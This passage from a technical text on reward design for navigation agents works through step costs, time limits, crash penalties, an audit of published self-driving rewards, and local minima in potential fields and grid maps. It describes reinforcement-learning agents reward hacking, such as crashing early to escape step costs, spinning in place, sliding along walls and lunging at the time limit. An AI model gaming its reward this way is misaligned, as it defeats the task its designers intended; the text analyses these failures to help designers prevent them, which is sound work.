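A cost on every step can instead lead the agent to crash early. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, hitting a wall ends the episode with a penalty of 10, and the limit is 100 moves. An agent at (−2,0) that hits the wall at once gets −1 − 10 = −11. If it wanders until time runs out, it gets −100. The shortest route to the goal takes 14 moves, for a return of −14 plus the bonus.

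Without a goal bonus, the reward is faulty because crashing is the best policy from this cell, and an agent that learns to crash is reward hacking. A bonus of 50 fixes the reward by raising the return for reaching the goal to 36. But an agent that has never found the goal can only compare −11 for crashing with −100 for neither crashing nor arriving, so it still learns to crash, this time because its search failed.

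Without discounting, a crash penalty above 99 would make wandering for the full 100 moves better than crashing at once. Keeping the penalty at 10 and cutting the time cost to 0.1 per move would do the same, giving −10 for wandering and −10.1 for crashing. Neither change helps much if the untrained agent will eventually hit a wall anyway. With a time cost of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, a crash on the first move gives −1,001 and a crash on the twentieth gives −1,020, so each move before an unavoidable crash lowers the total reward.

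Another remedy is to end the penalties only when the agent reaches the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version for a robot arm in which the episode ends only when the fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a timeout after 100 steps adds a penalty of 20 without ending the episode. An agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps gets −120 − 120 − 120 − 25 = −385.

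*Robot in a China Shop* (Bian, Mendez and Hadfield, 2021) uses a navigation reward that penalizes each step and each collision. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the agent can't escape the step penalties by crashing. The agent gets a small reward for arriving in time and a large penalty for running out of time.

Morad, Mecca and colleagues (2020) point out in *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* that when episodes continue after a collision, agents in many simulators learn to drive into a wall at an angle and slide along it. A real robot can't safely do that, so Morad and colleagues penalized every collision and ended the episode there. This made learning much harder. In their tests, the winning method of a 2019 indoor-navigation competition failed to learn an effective policy under this rule.

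### Spinning in place

Their own agent learned to avoid the penalty in a different way, by spinning in place. Its task was to steer by camera through scanned buildings and reach an object such as a football. It received 1 for reaching the object, lost 0.25 for a collision, and gained 0.01 times the distance it moved at each step. The spinning occurred when the reward had no further term for exploration. The researchers call this behavior a local maximum that "is difficult to escape".

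Finding the object earns 1 and spinning earns 0, but an unskilled agent that tries to find the object may collide, which subtracts 0.25. If a fraction p of its attempts succeed and the rest end in a collision, the average reward per attempt is p − 0.25(1 − p), leaving out the small movement term. This is positive only if p exceeds 0.2, so an agent that succeeds in fewer than one attempt in five does better by spinning. The movement term hardly changes this, because at the 0.2 distance units per step used in the experiments, the agent needs 125 steps to make up for one collision.

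The exploration bonus gives 0.25 whenever the agent gets far enough from everywhere it has been in the episode. Reaching one new place now offsets the penalty for one collision, so going out and crashing is no worse than spinning. The agent can't collect the bonus repeatedly by circling, but in a large building it could earn more by touring the rooms before finding the object. Four new places earn as much as the object, and finding the object ends the episode. Morad and colleagues' trained agents did find objects in unfamiliar buildings, so this possible fault did not prevent useful navigation.

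### What a time limit does

A time limit caps the reward for stalling, but it doesn't make prompt arrival the best policy. If the agent has 100 moves left, hovering at (0,1) is worth 31.7 instead of 50. With a goal bonus of 20, entering the goal at once is worth 20, while hovering for 99 moves and entering on the last one is worth 38.9. An agent that observes the time remaining would therefore reach the goal as late as possible in every episode and still have a 100% success rate.

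In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observed a similar effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent knew the remaining time, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". This is the right policy if the task really ends there, but it is useless for a robot that is supposed to keep going.

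The designer has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task or only divides training into convenient pieces. Pardo and colleagues give a different rule for each case, and both rules concern how the agent learns the value of a state. After an ordinary move, many methods adjust the estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. This is called *bootstrapping*. After a true ending, no more reward can follow, so the target is just r.

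If the time limit is part of the task, a timeout truly ends the episode, and the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Without it, the agent can't tell why the same cell sometimes leads to more reward and why the episode sometimes ends there. If the limit exists only for training, the learner should bootstrap at a timeout as it would after any other move.

Treating a training timeout as a true ending makes an agent undervalue distant goals. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and episodes start in random cells and last three moves. Away from the goals, a third of the agent's moves end at the time limit, so its value estimate becomes −1 + ⅔γV(s′) instead of −1 + γV(s′). This formula gives a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of 12.0, although walking to the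 goal from there is worth 44.6 without a time limit. A cell next to the smaller goal gets 19. The agent learned to head for whichever goal was closer, even when it didn't have time to get there. With bootstrapping at timeouts, it learned to head for the larger one.

The same correction let a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that the correction improved results significantly, particularly on two simulated walking tasks where agents often reach the time limit.

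Treating timeouts as true endings can hide a goal bonus that is too small. If an agent spends whole 100-move episodes at (0,1), one move in a hundred ends the episode. A learner that counts those moves as true endings will estimate the value of hovering at 0.5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 25, instead of 50. The agent will then go to the goal for a bonus of 30. If someone later corrects the timeout handling, the same reward will make the agent hover.

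A penalty for running out of time makes sense only if the time limit is part of the task. Bian and colleagues limited their episodes partly "to deter reward hacking", but their agent received only two images, its current view and a view of the target, so it could not tell how much time was left. This seems to have done little harm, since in simulation the agent reached 99.5% of its targets in about 12 steps on average, while failed runs lasted up to 200.

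### An audit of published driving rewards

The sums so far compare a few simple outcomes under a formula, which a designer can do before training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published research on self-driving cars. They propose eight checks, which look for:

1. shaping terms without a guarantee that they leave the best policies unchanged
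2. pairs of outcomes that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way
3. a higher tolerance for risk than people would accept
4. loopholes that trained agents exploit
5. outcomes that matter but are missing from the formula
6. two terms that count the same outcome
7. tuning of the reward by trial and error until the agent behaves well
8. publications that leave out part of the reward, the discount factor, the ending conditions or the length of a time step

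A failure on any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications, ten of them in detail. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the middle of its lane. Those 13 included eight of the papers examined in detail, none of which separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

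The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nobody would prefer the crash, but seven of the ten rewards gave it a higher return. The comparison could not be calculated for one of the other three.

One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It is mainly a progress reward of 1 per metre along the route. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 for progress and 3 for its gain in speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. Any progress reward has this problem if the crash penalty is smaller than the progress reward the agent can collect before crashing.

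Progress rewards also give too much credit for partial trips. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both earn the same average reward for progress, but passengers would much rather have the second. A bonus for arriving would give the second car a higher average reward.

### A worked indifference point

The two remaining rewards ranked a crash below staying parked, so the next question is how many crashes they tolerate. Knox and colleagues answer it with an *indifference point*, the success rate p at which driving and not driving have the same expected return:

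p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, whose simulated car had to cross an intersection. It lost 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and earned 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds. They don't discount:

- Success: 20 steps and the bonus, −0.2 + 1 = 0.8
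- Crash halfway: 10 steps and the penalty, −0.1 − 10 = −10.1
- Staying parked: 100 steps, −1

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349, so driving is worthwhile under this reward even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. At that rate, the car crashes about once every 0.11 km, which is the length of five successful crossings and half of a failed one.

The step cost contributes to this because it penalizes a car that waits. Without it, the three returns would be 1, −10 and 0, and the tolerated crash rate would fall from 16.5% to 9.1%. Discounting each step at the 0.99 used in training changes the rate to 12.9%. With the step cost left in, the collision penalty would have to be about 1,800 instead of 10 to make the reward neutral at one crash in a thousand attempts.

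The other reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine, tolerating one crash per 1.02 km. (The printed return for a crash, −515.71, leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including it gives −2,341.86, which does produce the published p of 0.9617.) Knox and colleagues estimate that this threshold is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than those teenagers', although one was for a racing video game, where the comparison isn't fair.

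A designer might keep the crash penalty small deliberately, because an untrained car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty would teach it to stay parked, just as Morad and colleagues' agent learned to spin. Knox and colleagues accept that danger, but they suggest setting the true penalty at a realistic level, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it as the car improves. This seems right as long as the final stage of training uses the full penalty. If training stops earlier, the agent has learned to accept crashes under the smaller penalty.

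### What an audit on paper can miss

An audit compares only the outcomes someone thought of, such as parking, crashing and arriving, but an agent may find another. The fourth check therefore needs a trained agent. The auditor picks a run with an odd behaviour, calculates its return, and compares it with the return of the same run without that behaviour. If the odd version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The reward formula alone would not reveal that an agent can gain by sliding along walls, for example, because sliding depends on how the simulator handles contact.

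Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed any. All eight groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward until their agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the learning algorithm, training time and test roads that the designers used, and readers can't tell this from the formula.

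Published reward formulas are often incomplete. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details of the other nine from their authors.

Nor can the arithmetic predict whether training will find the best policy, as the crashing agent at (−2,0) shows.

### The same audit on a recent reward

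*From Seeing to Experiencing*, the 2025 paper on sidewalk robots that uses a goal bonus of 2,000, gives enough detail to repeat most of these checks. The discount factor is 0.99, and an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides (−200) or leaves the walkable area (−10). The reward includes the distance term 1 − tanh(d/σ) at two scales, σ = 10 and σ = 2, but the paper doesn't give their weights. The calculations below are not from the paper and assume a weight of 1 for each.

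An agent hovering one metre from the goal, which the paper's benchmark already counts as an arrival, gets 0.90 + 0.54 = 1.44 per step from the two distance terms. Staying there forever gives a total of 144, far less than 2,000. The distance terms would need weights of about 14 before hovering gave more reward.

Another term, meant to reward the robot for moving towards the goal, is printed as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its velocity and the goal direction, divided by the distance. This formula gives a larger reward for moving away from the goal, so the sign is probably a misprint. The term's weight is also missing, but at a weight of 1 it could add at most 2 per step at this distance. That would raise the reward for hovering to at most 344, which doesn't change the result.

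The margin shrinks if the robot is near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. A bonus of 2,000 that is 262 steps away has a discounted value of only about 144. If the detour were longer, staying behind the wall would be the better policy, ignoring the smaller rewards along the way.

The reward has no time cost, and its distance terms are always positive. The penalty for being close to an obstacle is at most 0.02 per step, or 2 over an endless run. Standing still is therefore better than leaving the walkable area (−10) or colliding (−200), so this reward passes the check for crashing early that seven of the nine driving rewards failed.

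The large goal bonus makes the robot tolerate frequent crashes. If it starts far enough away for the distance terms to be negligible, standing still is worth about 0. Without discounting, trying to reach the goal then breaks even at a success rate of 200/2,200, or 9%, which means ten collisions in eleven attempts. On a trip of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the bonus discounted to the start is 739 and the penalty for a crash halfway is 122, which raises the break-even success rate to 14%.

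Considering the distance terms alone, a bonus of 200 would be enough to prevent hovering at one metre. With the same collision penalty, it would put the undiscounted indifference point at 50%. To move that point to one crash per thousand attempts with the bonus at 2,000, the designers would need a collision penalty of about two million. Making the goal bonus very large to prevent hovering therefore makes the collision penalty nearly irrelevant.

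The paper's results don't show whether this mattered in practice. In test scenes with static obstacles, the full system succeeded in 57% of episodes and averaged 0.69 collisions per episode. Before reinforcement learning, the same model succeeded in 42% and averaged 0.87 collisions, so training with this reward reduced collisions. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to the robot's lack of 3D perception. A variant labelled S2E-PPO reached the goal in only 15% of episodes even in empty scenes, compared with 82% for the full system. It probably used the same reward, and if so, strongly rewarding arrival was not enough to teach it to reach the goal reliably.

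## Finding local minima before training

A large goal bonus can make reaching the goal the best policy and still leave local minima along the way, where every small move looks worse. These minima depend on the map and on how the designer measures distance, so the designer can find them before training.

On an open floor, the straight-line distance to the goal has a single minimum, at the goal. Obstacles add local minima, such as (−2,0) on the small map, because straight-line distance doesn't include the detour around them.

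The same thing can happen without a wall. In the simplest example from Trott and colleagues, the agent moves along a bent, ring-shaped track and can't leave it. The track comes near the goal, then bends away before reaching it. An agent that keeps reducing its straight-line distance to the goal stops where the track begins to bend away.

### Potential fields in robotics

Robot engineers met these traps decades ago in robots that did no learning. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, steered a robot arm with an *artificial potential field*, which assigns a number to every position. The number is lowest at the goal and rises steeply near obstacles. The controller pushes the robot in the direction where the number falls fastest, as if the robot were rolling downhill. This needs no path search, so Khatib's controller could update its commands 225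 times a second on the computers of the time and avoid moving obstacles.

The field is a sum of an attraction to the goal and a repulsion from each obstacle. *FACA* (2025), a paper on collision avoidance among several robots, gives the standard formulas. With the attraction's strength and the range of the repulsion both set to 1, they are

- attraction: ½D², where D is the distance to the goal
- repulsion: ½η(1/ρ − 1)², where ρ is the clearance to the obstacle and η sets the strength, with no repulsion at clearances above 1

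Suppose the goal is at x = 0, the near surface of an obstacle is at x = 2, and the robot comes in along the x-axis from the far right. The attraction pulls it towards the goal with a force of x, and the repulsion pushes it back with a force of η(1/ρ − 1)/ρ². With η = 0.625, the two forces balance at x = 2.5, where the clearance is 0.5:

0.625 × (2 − 1)/0.25 = 2.5

The attraction is stronger than the repulsion farther out and weaker closer in, so a robot on this line comes to rest at x = 2.5. Khatib wrote that local minima can lead to "a stable positioning of the robot before reaching its goal". He recommended leaving the overall route to a separate planner, which would give the controller a series of intermediate goals.

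Adding more obstacles makes the problem worse. Koditschek (1989), in *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions*, reports that as researchers added repulsions to the sum, they kept finding new minima, both in simulations and on real machines, where robots would "stall out" before reaching the goal.

### Why flat obstacles trap and round ones don't

Whether the robot stays at x = 2.5 depends on what happens if something nudges it sideways by a small distance y. The attraction pulls it back towards the line with a force of y, while the effect of the repulsion depends on the obstacle's shape.

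If the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.5, its centre is at x = 1.5, one unit from the robot. The repulsion points away from that centre, so it pushes a robot displaced sideways by y farther out, with a sideways force of 2.5y. The net force is 1.5y outwards, so the robot slides round the disc and on to the goal. The balance point is a *saddle*, a minimum of the potential in one direction and a maximum in another. If the robot's speed equals the force on it, a sideways displacement of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about three units of time.

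In front of a flat wall, the repulsion points straight back wherever the robot stands. Nothing opposes the sideways pull of the attraction, so the robot returns to the line and stays at the balance point, x = 2.5, which is therefore a true local minimum.

For shapes in between, let R be the radius of the circle that best fits the obstacle's near face. The balance point is a saddle if R is smaller than the distance from that face to the goal behind it, and a minimum if R is larger. To derive this, let F be the size of each of the two equal forces at the balance point. A sideways nudge of y produces an inward force of Fy/D and an outward force of Fy/(R + ρ). The outward force is larger when R < D − ρ, and D − ρ is the distance from the face to the goal. The rule holds for any η and any force formulas, as long as the attraction depends only on D and the repulsion only on ρ.

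In the example, the goal is 2 units behind the face. The disc has R = 0.5, and a flat wall has an infinite R. An ellipse as deep as the disc but 3 units wide has R = 1.5²/0.5 = 4.5, so it traps the robot even though it is curved. It would not trap the robot if the goal were more than 4.5 units behind its face.

Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, prove a result of this kind for a different potential and a much wider range of attractions. Their potential has a single minimum if the obstacles aren't too flat and the attraction is about equally steep in all directions, or if the goal is far from every obstacle relative to the obstacle's size. Flatness also matters in *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024), where a vehicle stops in front of a flat obstacle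 but gets past a strongly curved one. At every such stopping point in that paper, the vehicle, the nearest point of the obstacle and the goal lie on one straight line. A designer can therefore look for traps by drawing lines from the goal that leave the far side of an obstacle at a right angle.

*Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) also finds minima near the boundaries of wide obstacles, and finds more of them as the number of obstacles grows. It suggests that the limitation is "intrinsic to the problem" and that a robot therefore needs more information than the local slope.

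A pocket is worse than a flat wall because its sides push the robot back towards the middle. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, give a U-shaped obstacle as their example of a trap. They had spent years running a 125 kg robot on potential fields. They first wrote rules for escaping traps, but the resulting routes were likely to be poor, so they had the software detect traps and then call a route planner. They later gave up potential fields altogether, partly because of traps but also because the robot swung from side to side along walls and in narrow corridors, in one run until it hit something.

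### What a smooth function can and can't avoid

The minima come from how the attraction and repulsions are combined, so a better combination might avoid them. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, found one for a round room with any number of separate round obstacles, whose positions and sizes the designer knows exactly. The potential is

φ = D² / (D²ᵏ + β)^(1/k)

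Here β is the product of one factor for the outer wall and one for each obstacle. Each factor is 0 on its own boundary and positive in the free space. So φ is 0 at the goal and 1 on every boundary.

The theorem is that every such room has a number N such that the goal is the only minimum for every whole number k of at least N. Raising k moves the other *stationary points*, where the slope is zero, towards the surfaces of the obstacles. A stationary point close to a round surface can't be a minimum, because sliding along the surface lowers φ. If the disc from the example is in a room of radius 5 centred on the goal, the stationary point behind the disc is a saddle at x = 2.83 for k = 2, 2.26 for k = 5 and 2.11 for k = 10.

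Rimon and Koditschek call a function like this a *navigation function*. It must be smooth, have its only minimum at the goal and take the same maximum value on every boundary. Each of its stationary points must also be a clear minimum, maximum or saddle. *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* (LaValle, 2020) explains the last requirement using a plateau, where a robot has no slope to follow.

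No smooth function can get rid of the saddles. *Stability and stabilization* explains why with the example of a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. From some positions the dog should pass on the left and from others on the right, so somewhere between them the choice has to switch. A smooth function's slope can't switch direction abruptly, so it has to pass through zero. A robot that starts exactly at that point stays there.

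In a flat room with M separate obstacles, if the function is highest on all the boundaries, the number of minima minus the number of saddles plus the number of interior peaks is 1 − M. If the only minimum is at the goal, there must be at least M saddles. But the starting points from which a robot ends at a saddle form lines of zero area, so a robot placed at random reaches the goal with probability 1.

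Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, extend the result to any room that can be smoothly deformed into one with round obstacles. The U-shaped wall on the small map can be smoothly deformed into a disc once its corners are rounded off, so even this trap has a smooth potential whose only minimum is the goal. But building that potential requires complete knowledge of the map. LaValle adds that the method is hard to apply correctly to complicated problems with many dimensions.

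Geodesic distance also has no false minima, and it has no saddles because it is not smooth everywhere. It has a kink along the middle of the pocket, where the routes over the top and under the bottom are equally long.

### Shallow traps, deep traps and noise

Random movement is another remedy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a "jiggle", a small random change to the robot's position that gets it out of a minimum. At a saddle, any nudge is enough. Elamvazhuthi's *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) proves that simple controllers with noise in their commands can reach the goal from every starting point in a connected space with obstacles, which no smooth controller without noise can do. But he warns of *metastability*, where the robot may stay near a non-convex obstacle, such as a U-shaped one, for a very long time before it eventually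 gets out.

The time to escape a trap depends on its depth, meaning how far the distance has to rise before it can fall below its value at the bottom of the trap. Suppose a robot raises its distance with probability 0.1 at each move and otherwise lowers it, or stays in place at the bottom. It needs 10 moves on average to climb one unit from the bottom. To climb the six units from (−2,0) to the outer corner of the small map, it needs about 750,000 moves, because it almost always slides back before it gets there. If it were equally likely to raise or lower the distance, it would need only 42 moves, but it would no longer be following the slope.

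A list of local minima is more useful if it gives the depth of each one, because exploration noise during training will usually get an agent out of a trap one cell deep but can't be relied on to get it out of one six cells deep.

### Penalties for coming close to obstacles

Many navigation rewards include a repulsion too, as a penalty for coming near an obstacle. It can create stopping places even where the distance term alone has none. Mahadevan and Iyer (2020), in *Collision Avoidance Robotics Via Meta-Learning (CARML)*, trained a simulated vehicle with a laser scanner on a reward of this form. On every step it receives

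- −0.2 times its distance to the goal, plus 200 if it has arrived
- −0.2(0.75 − c) if its clearance c to an obstacle is between 0.25 and 0.75
- −1.5 if its clearance is below 0.25

The paper doesn't analyse how these terms combine, but this is easy to calculate for a vehicle driving straight at an obstacle with the goal directly behind it. Each unit of approach adds 0.2 to the reward through the distance term. Between clearances of 0.75 and 0.25, the penalty subtracts the same amount, so the reward per step is constant. At a clearance of 0.25, the penalty jumps from 0.1 to 1.5, a loss equal to seven units of progress. If the penalty were any steeper between those clearances, the reward on this line would be highest where the penalty begins.

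None of the trained vehicles navigated successfully. Mahadevan and Iyer describe the result as reward hacking that reached "local minima in cost", but their experiments failed in different ways. In one run they left out the reward of 200 for arrival, and the vehicle learned to crash as soon as possible. The reward was faulty because crashing ended the episode and stopped the distance cost from accumulating. When they included the arrival reward and widened the penalty zones, the vehicle turned towards the goal and stopped near its starting point. Standing three units from the goal for all 300 steps would add up to a distance cost of 180, so without heavy discounting, arriving was clearly better and training had failed to find a policy that did so. The shelf may not have caused this failure, since the paper doesn't say whether the vehicle was near an obstacle when it stopped.

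They then tried a reward that did not use distance, giving −1 per step, −100 for a collision and 200 for arrival. It had no local minimum of distance, but the vehicle still drove into obstacles. The step cost again favours crashing over wandering, so learning can settle in a local optimum even without a local minimum on the map. Without discounting, a crash on the tenth step earns −109, while 300 steps of wandering earn −300.

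Proximity penalties also matter at doorways. Koren and Borenstein explain that the repulsions from the two sides of a doorway add up to a force pointing straight back from the opening, so the robot may turn away from a gap it could fit through. A reinforcement learner can go through anyway if the reward that follows exceeds the total penalty. Kästner and colleagues subtract 1.25 for every step within 0.345 m of an obstacle and give 45 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, 36 steps that close to an obstacle cancel the goal reward.

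### Staying or taking the detour

The doorway shows the main difference between a potential-field robot and a reinforcement learner. The robot compares its position with the positions next to it, while the learner tries to maximise its return over the whole episode, so it may gain by moving away from the goal for a while. Training might stall at a local minimum of distance, even though the best policy may continue past it.

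On the small map, the question is whether an agent at (−2,0) earns more by staying or by taking the 14-move detour. Suppose each move gives −d′, the negative of the new distance, and there is no goal bonus. On the detour the distance after each move is

3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

The penalties along the detour add up to 61, while staying behind the wall gives a penalty of 2 per move. Without discounting, staying is better if the agent has 30 or fewer moves left, and the detour is better with 31 or more. A time limit can therefore change the best policy from going to the goal to staying behind the wall.

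Discounting has a similar effect because the large penalties come early in the detour and the benefit comes after it. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the total discounted penalty is 36.6 for the detour and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 for staying forever, so an agent that learns to stay has learned the optimal policy for this reward. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 57.9 for the detour and 200 for staying, so the detour is much better. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.96.

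The table compares this level reward with the progress reward and potential-based shaping. The last column gives the goal bonus above which the detour is the better choice.

| Reward per move | γ | Stay at (−2,0) | Detour | Goal bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d′ | 0.9 | −20 | −36.6 | 65.3 |
| −d′ | 0.99 | −200 | −57.9 | none |
| d − d′ | 0.9 | 0 | −1.7 | 6.5 |
| d − d′ | 0.99 | 0 | 1.4 | none |
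| d − γd′ | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | any above 0 |
| d − γd′ | 0.99 | 2 | 2 | any above 0 |

Under the progress reward, the agent loses 1 on each of the detour's first six moves and gains 1 on each of the last eight. That is a net gain of 2 without discounting, but at γ = 0.9 the early losses outweigh the later gains.

The progress reward equals potential-based shaping minus (1 − γ)d′. The shaping doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so over an endless run the progress and level rewards rank all policies identically, and the best policy switches from staying to the detour at the same γ under both. Choosing progress over level therefore doesn't remove the preference for staying, but a smaller goal bonus is enough to overcome it. At γ = 0.9, the bonus can be a tenth of what the level reward needs.

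Potential-based shaping removes the local minimum, as follows from the invariance theorem. Both choices earn 2, so any goal bonus makes the detour better. But with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 at the end of the detour is worth only 0.25 at the start. The detour is then better by only a small margin, which an agent with imperfect estimates can easily miss.

### Checking a map before training

These calculations work for one trap and one detour. For a whole map, a designer can let a computer do the equivalent in a few steps:

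1. Lay a coarse grid over the map and calculate the distance the reward uses for every free cell, including any proximity penalty. List the cells, other than the goal, that have no better neighbour.
2. Measure the depth of each listed cell. Allow only cells up to a certain distance, and raise that limit until an allowed path connects the listed cell to one with a lower distance.
3. Solve the grid with the actual reward, discount factor and ending rules, using value iteration.
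4. Follow the best actions from every cell where an episode can start, and compare the place where each run ends with the goal.

On the small map, the list contains only (−2,0). The limit has to rise to 8 before a path gets out, so the trap is six units deep. Of the 45 free cells drawn on the map, 19 lead to (−2,0) if the agent always lowers its distance, and another four may, depending on which of two equally good moves it picks.

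A grid with four moves produces some false positives. Even a single blocked cell between the agent and the goal creates a local minimum, because moving sideways increases the distance by one unit. In continuous space, the agent could slide around the same obstacle. These minima are only one unit deep, so the second step distinguishes them from serious ones.

*Value iteration* calculates the best achievable return V(s) from every state s. It starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replaces each value with

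V(s) = max [r + γV(s′)]

where the maximum is over the actions available in s. States that end the episode keep the value 0. When the values stop changing, the action that gives the maximum is the best one in each state. If the time limit is a real part of the task, the designer runs as many rounds as there are moves and keeps the values from every round, since the best action may depend on the time left.

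Checking every start is important. With the level reward −d′, γ = 0.9 and a goal bonus of 50, the best policy from S goes round the wall to the goal. From (−4,0), which is two cells closer to the goal than S in a straight line, the best policy walks to (−2,0) and stays there. The same is true of seven of the nine cells in the pocket. A designer who checked only S would approve this reward and miss that an agent that wandered into the pocket during training could get a higher return by staying there than by going to the goal.

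If the best policy ends somewhere other than the goal, the designer should change the bonus, the discount factor or the form of the distance term before training. If it ends at the goal but the list contains a deep minimum, training may fail to find that policy, as in the maze of Trott and colleagues. A different distance measure or training method may help in that case, but a larger bonus will not.

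The discount factor in the coarse grid also has to match the time a robot takes to cross a cell. If crossing one cell takes ten control steps and training uses γ = 0.99 per control step, the discount per cell is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Under the level reward without a bonus, the best policy is then again to stay in the pocket. The detour becomes better only if γ per control step is about 0.996 or higher. A designer who used 0.99 as the discount per cell would wrongly conclude that the detour was already better.

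The grid cells also have to be small enough, because an opening narrower than a cell disappears from the grid. A robot that can't turn on the spot may be unable to follow a route that the grid allows. If the reward depends on heading or speed, the state has to include them. Value iteration also assumes that the agent knows where it is on the map. An agent that sees only a camera image or a small patch of its surroundings may not be able to tell the pocket from an ordinary corridor, so even the best policy it can represent may perform worse than the one computed on the grid.

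## Choosing a distance that respects obstacles

A designer who finds a deep local minimum on the map can remove it by changing how the reward measures distance. Geodesic distance, which respects the walls, has no minimum except the goal. On a grid, a computer can calculate it by flooding outwards from the goal. The goal gets the number 0 and its free neighbours get 1. Every free cell next to a 1 that has no number yet gets 2, and so on until the flood has reached every cell it can. On the small map, the result is:

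```
   y
   3   9  8  7  6  5  4  3  4
   2  10  9  #  #  #  #  2  3
   1  11 10 11 12 13  #  1  2
   0  12 11 12 13 14  #  0  1
  -1  11 10 11 12 13  #  1  2
  -2  10  9  #  #  #  #  2  3
  -3   9  8  7  6  5  4  3  4
   x  -6 -5 -4 -3 -2 -1  0  1
```

One flood gives the distance from every cell, so the designer doesn't need a separate search for each starting point. Where moves have different lengths, Dijkstra's algorithm can find these distances. It always extends the flood from the cell with the lowest distance so far, and lowers a neighbour's distance whenever it finds a shorter path there.

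The grid adds some error. With only four moves, the distance along a diagonal comes out 41% too long. Adding diagonal moves of length √2 cuts the worst error on open floor to about 8%. The designer should also thicken the walls on the grid by the robot's radius, or the shortest path may run through a gap too narrow for the robot.

### Why the pocket disappears

If a cell is at geodesic distance n ≥ 1 from the goal, the next cell on a shortest path to the goal is at distance n − 1. The rest of the path reaches the goal in n − 1 moves, and any shorter route from the next cell would give the original cell a route shorter than n. Every reachable cell except the goal therefore has a neighbour exactly one move closer, and an agent starting at distance n reaches the goal in n moves by always moving to such a neighbour.

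The cell (−2,0), which had the lowest straight-line distance in the pocket, has the highest geodesic distance on the drawn map, and every move out of the pocket reduces that distance. At (−5,0), moving up and moving down are equally good, and either one leads to the goal.

With geodesic distance, the agent's decision to take the detour also no longer depends on the discount factor. With straight-line progress and γ = 0.9, an agent at (−2,0) needed a goal bonus above 6.5 before the detour was worth taking. With geodesic progress, each of the 14 moves earns 1, so the detour is worth 7.7 without a bonus, and staying is worth 0. Because the first move already earns 1, the agent would leave even if it valued only its next reward.

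The proof assumes that the designer's map is correct. If the map wrongly showed an opening at (−1,0), the flood would give (−2,0) a distance of 2, and the trap would return.

### A map for the trainer, not for the agent

The price of geodesic distance is that someone needs a map of every training environment. The trained agent doesn't need one, because it no longer receives rewards. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, describes this arrangement for Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor navigation. The agent sees through a camera and knows where the goal is relative to itself. It can turn by 10°, move forward by 0.25 m or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal. The reward at each step is

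dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.0001, plus 2.5 on success

where d is the geodesic distance in metres. When Song removed the distance term, the agent "fail[ed] completely". The sizes of the terms make this plausible. A forward move can earn up to 0.25 through the distance term, while the time cost for a whole episode of 500 steps is only 0.05. Without the distance term, the reward is nearly sparse, and the agent must not only come across the goal by chance but also stop there. Song adds that the time cost should in principle favour short paths, but inaccurate value estimates limit its effect.

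With the full reward, a PPO agent trained in four buildings succeeded in 96.75% of episodes with new pairs of start and goal points in those buildings. But the agent depended on receiving the goal's position relative to its own. In a single-room version of the task, Song replaced the relative position with the goal's fixed coordinates, and success fell by 40%, as much as if the agent had received no goal.

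Training can still fail when geodesic distance replaces straight-line distance. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents never learned the task even with a bonus based on the shortest open path.

### Why agents still oscillate

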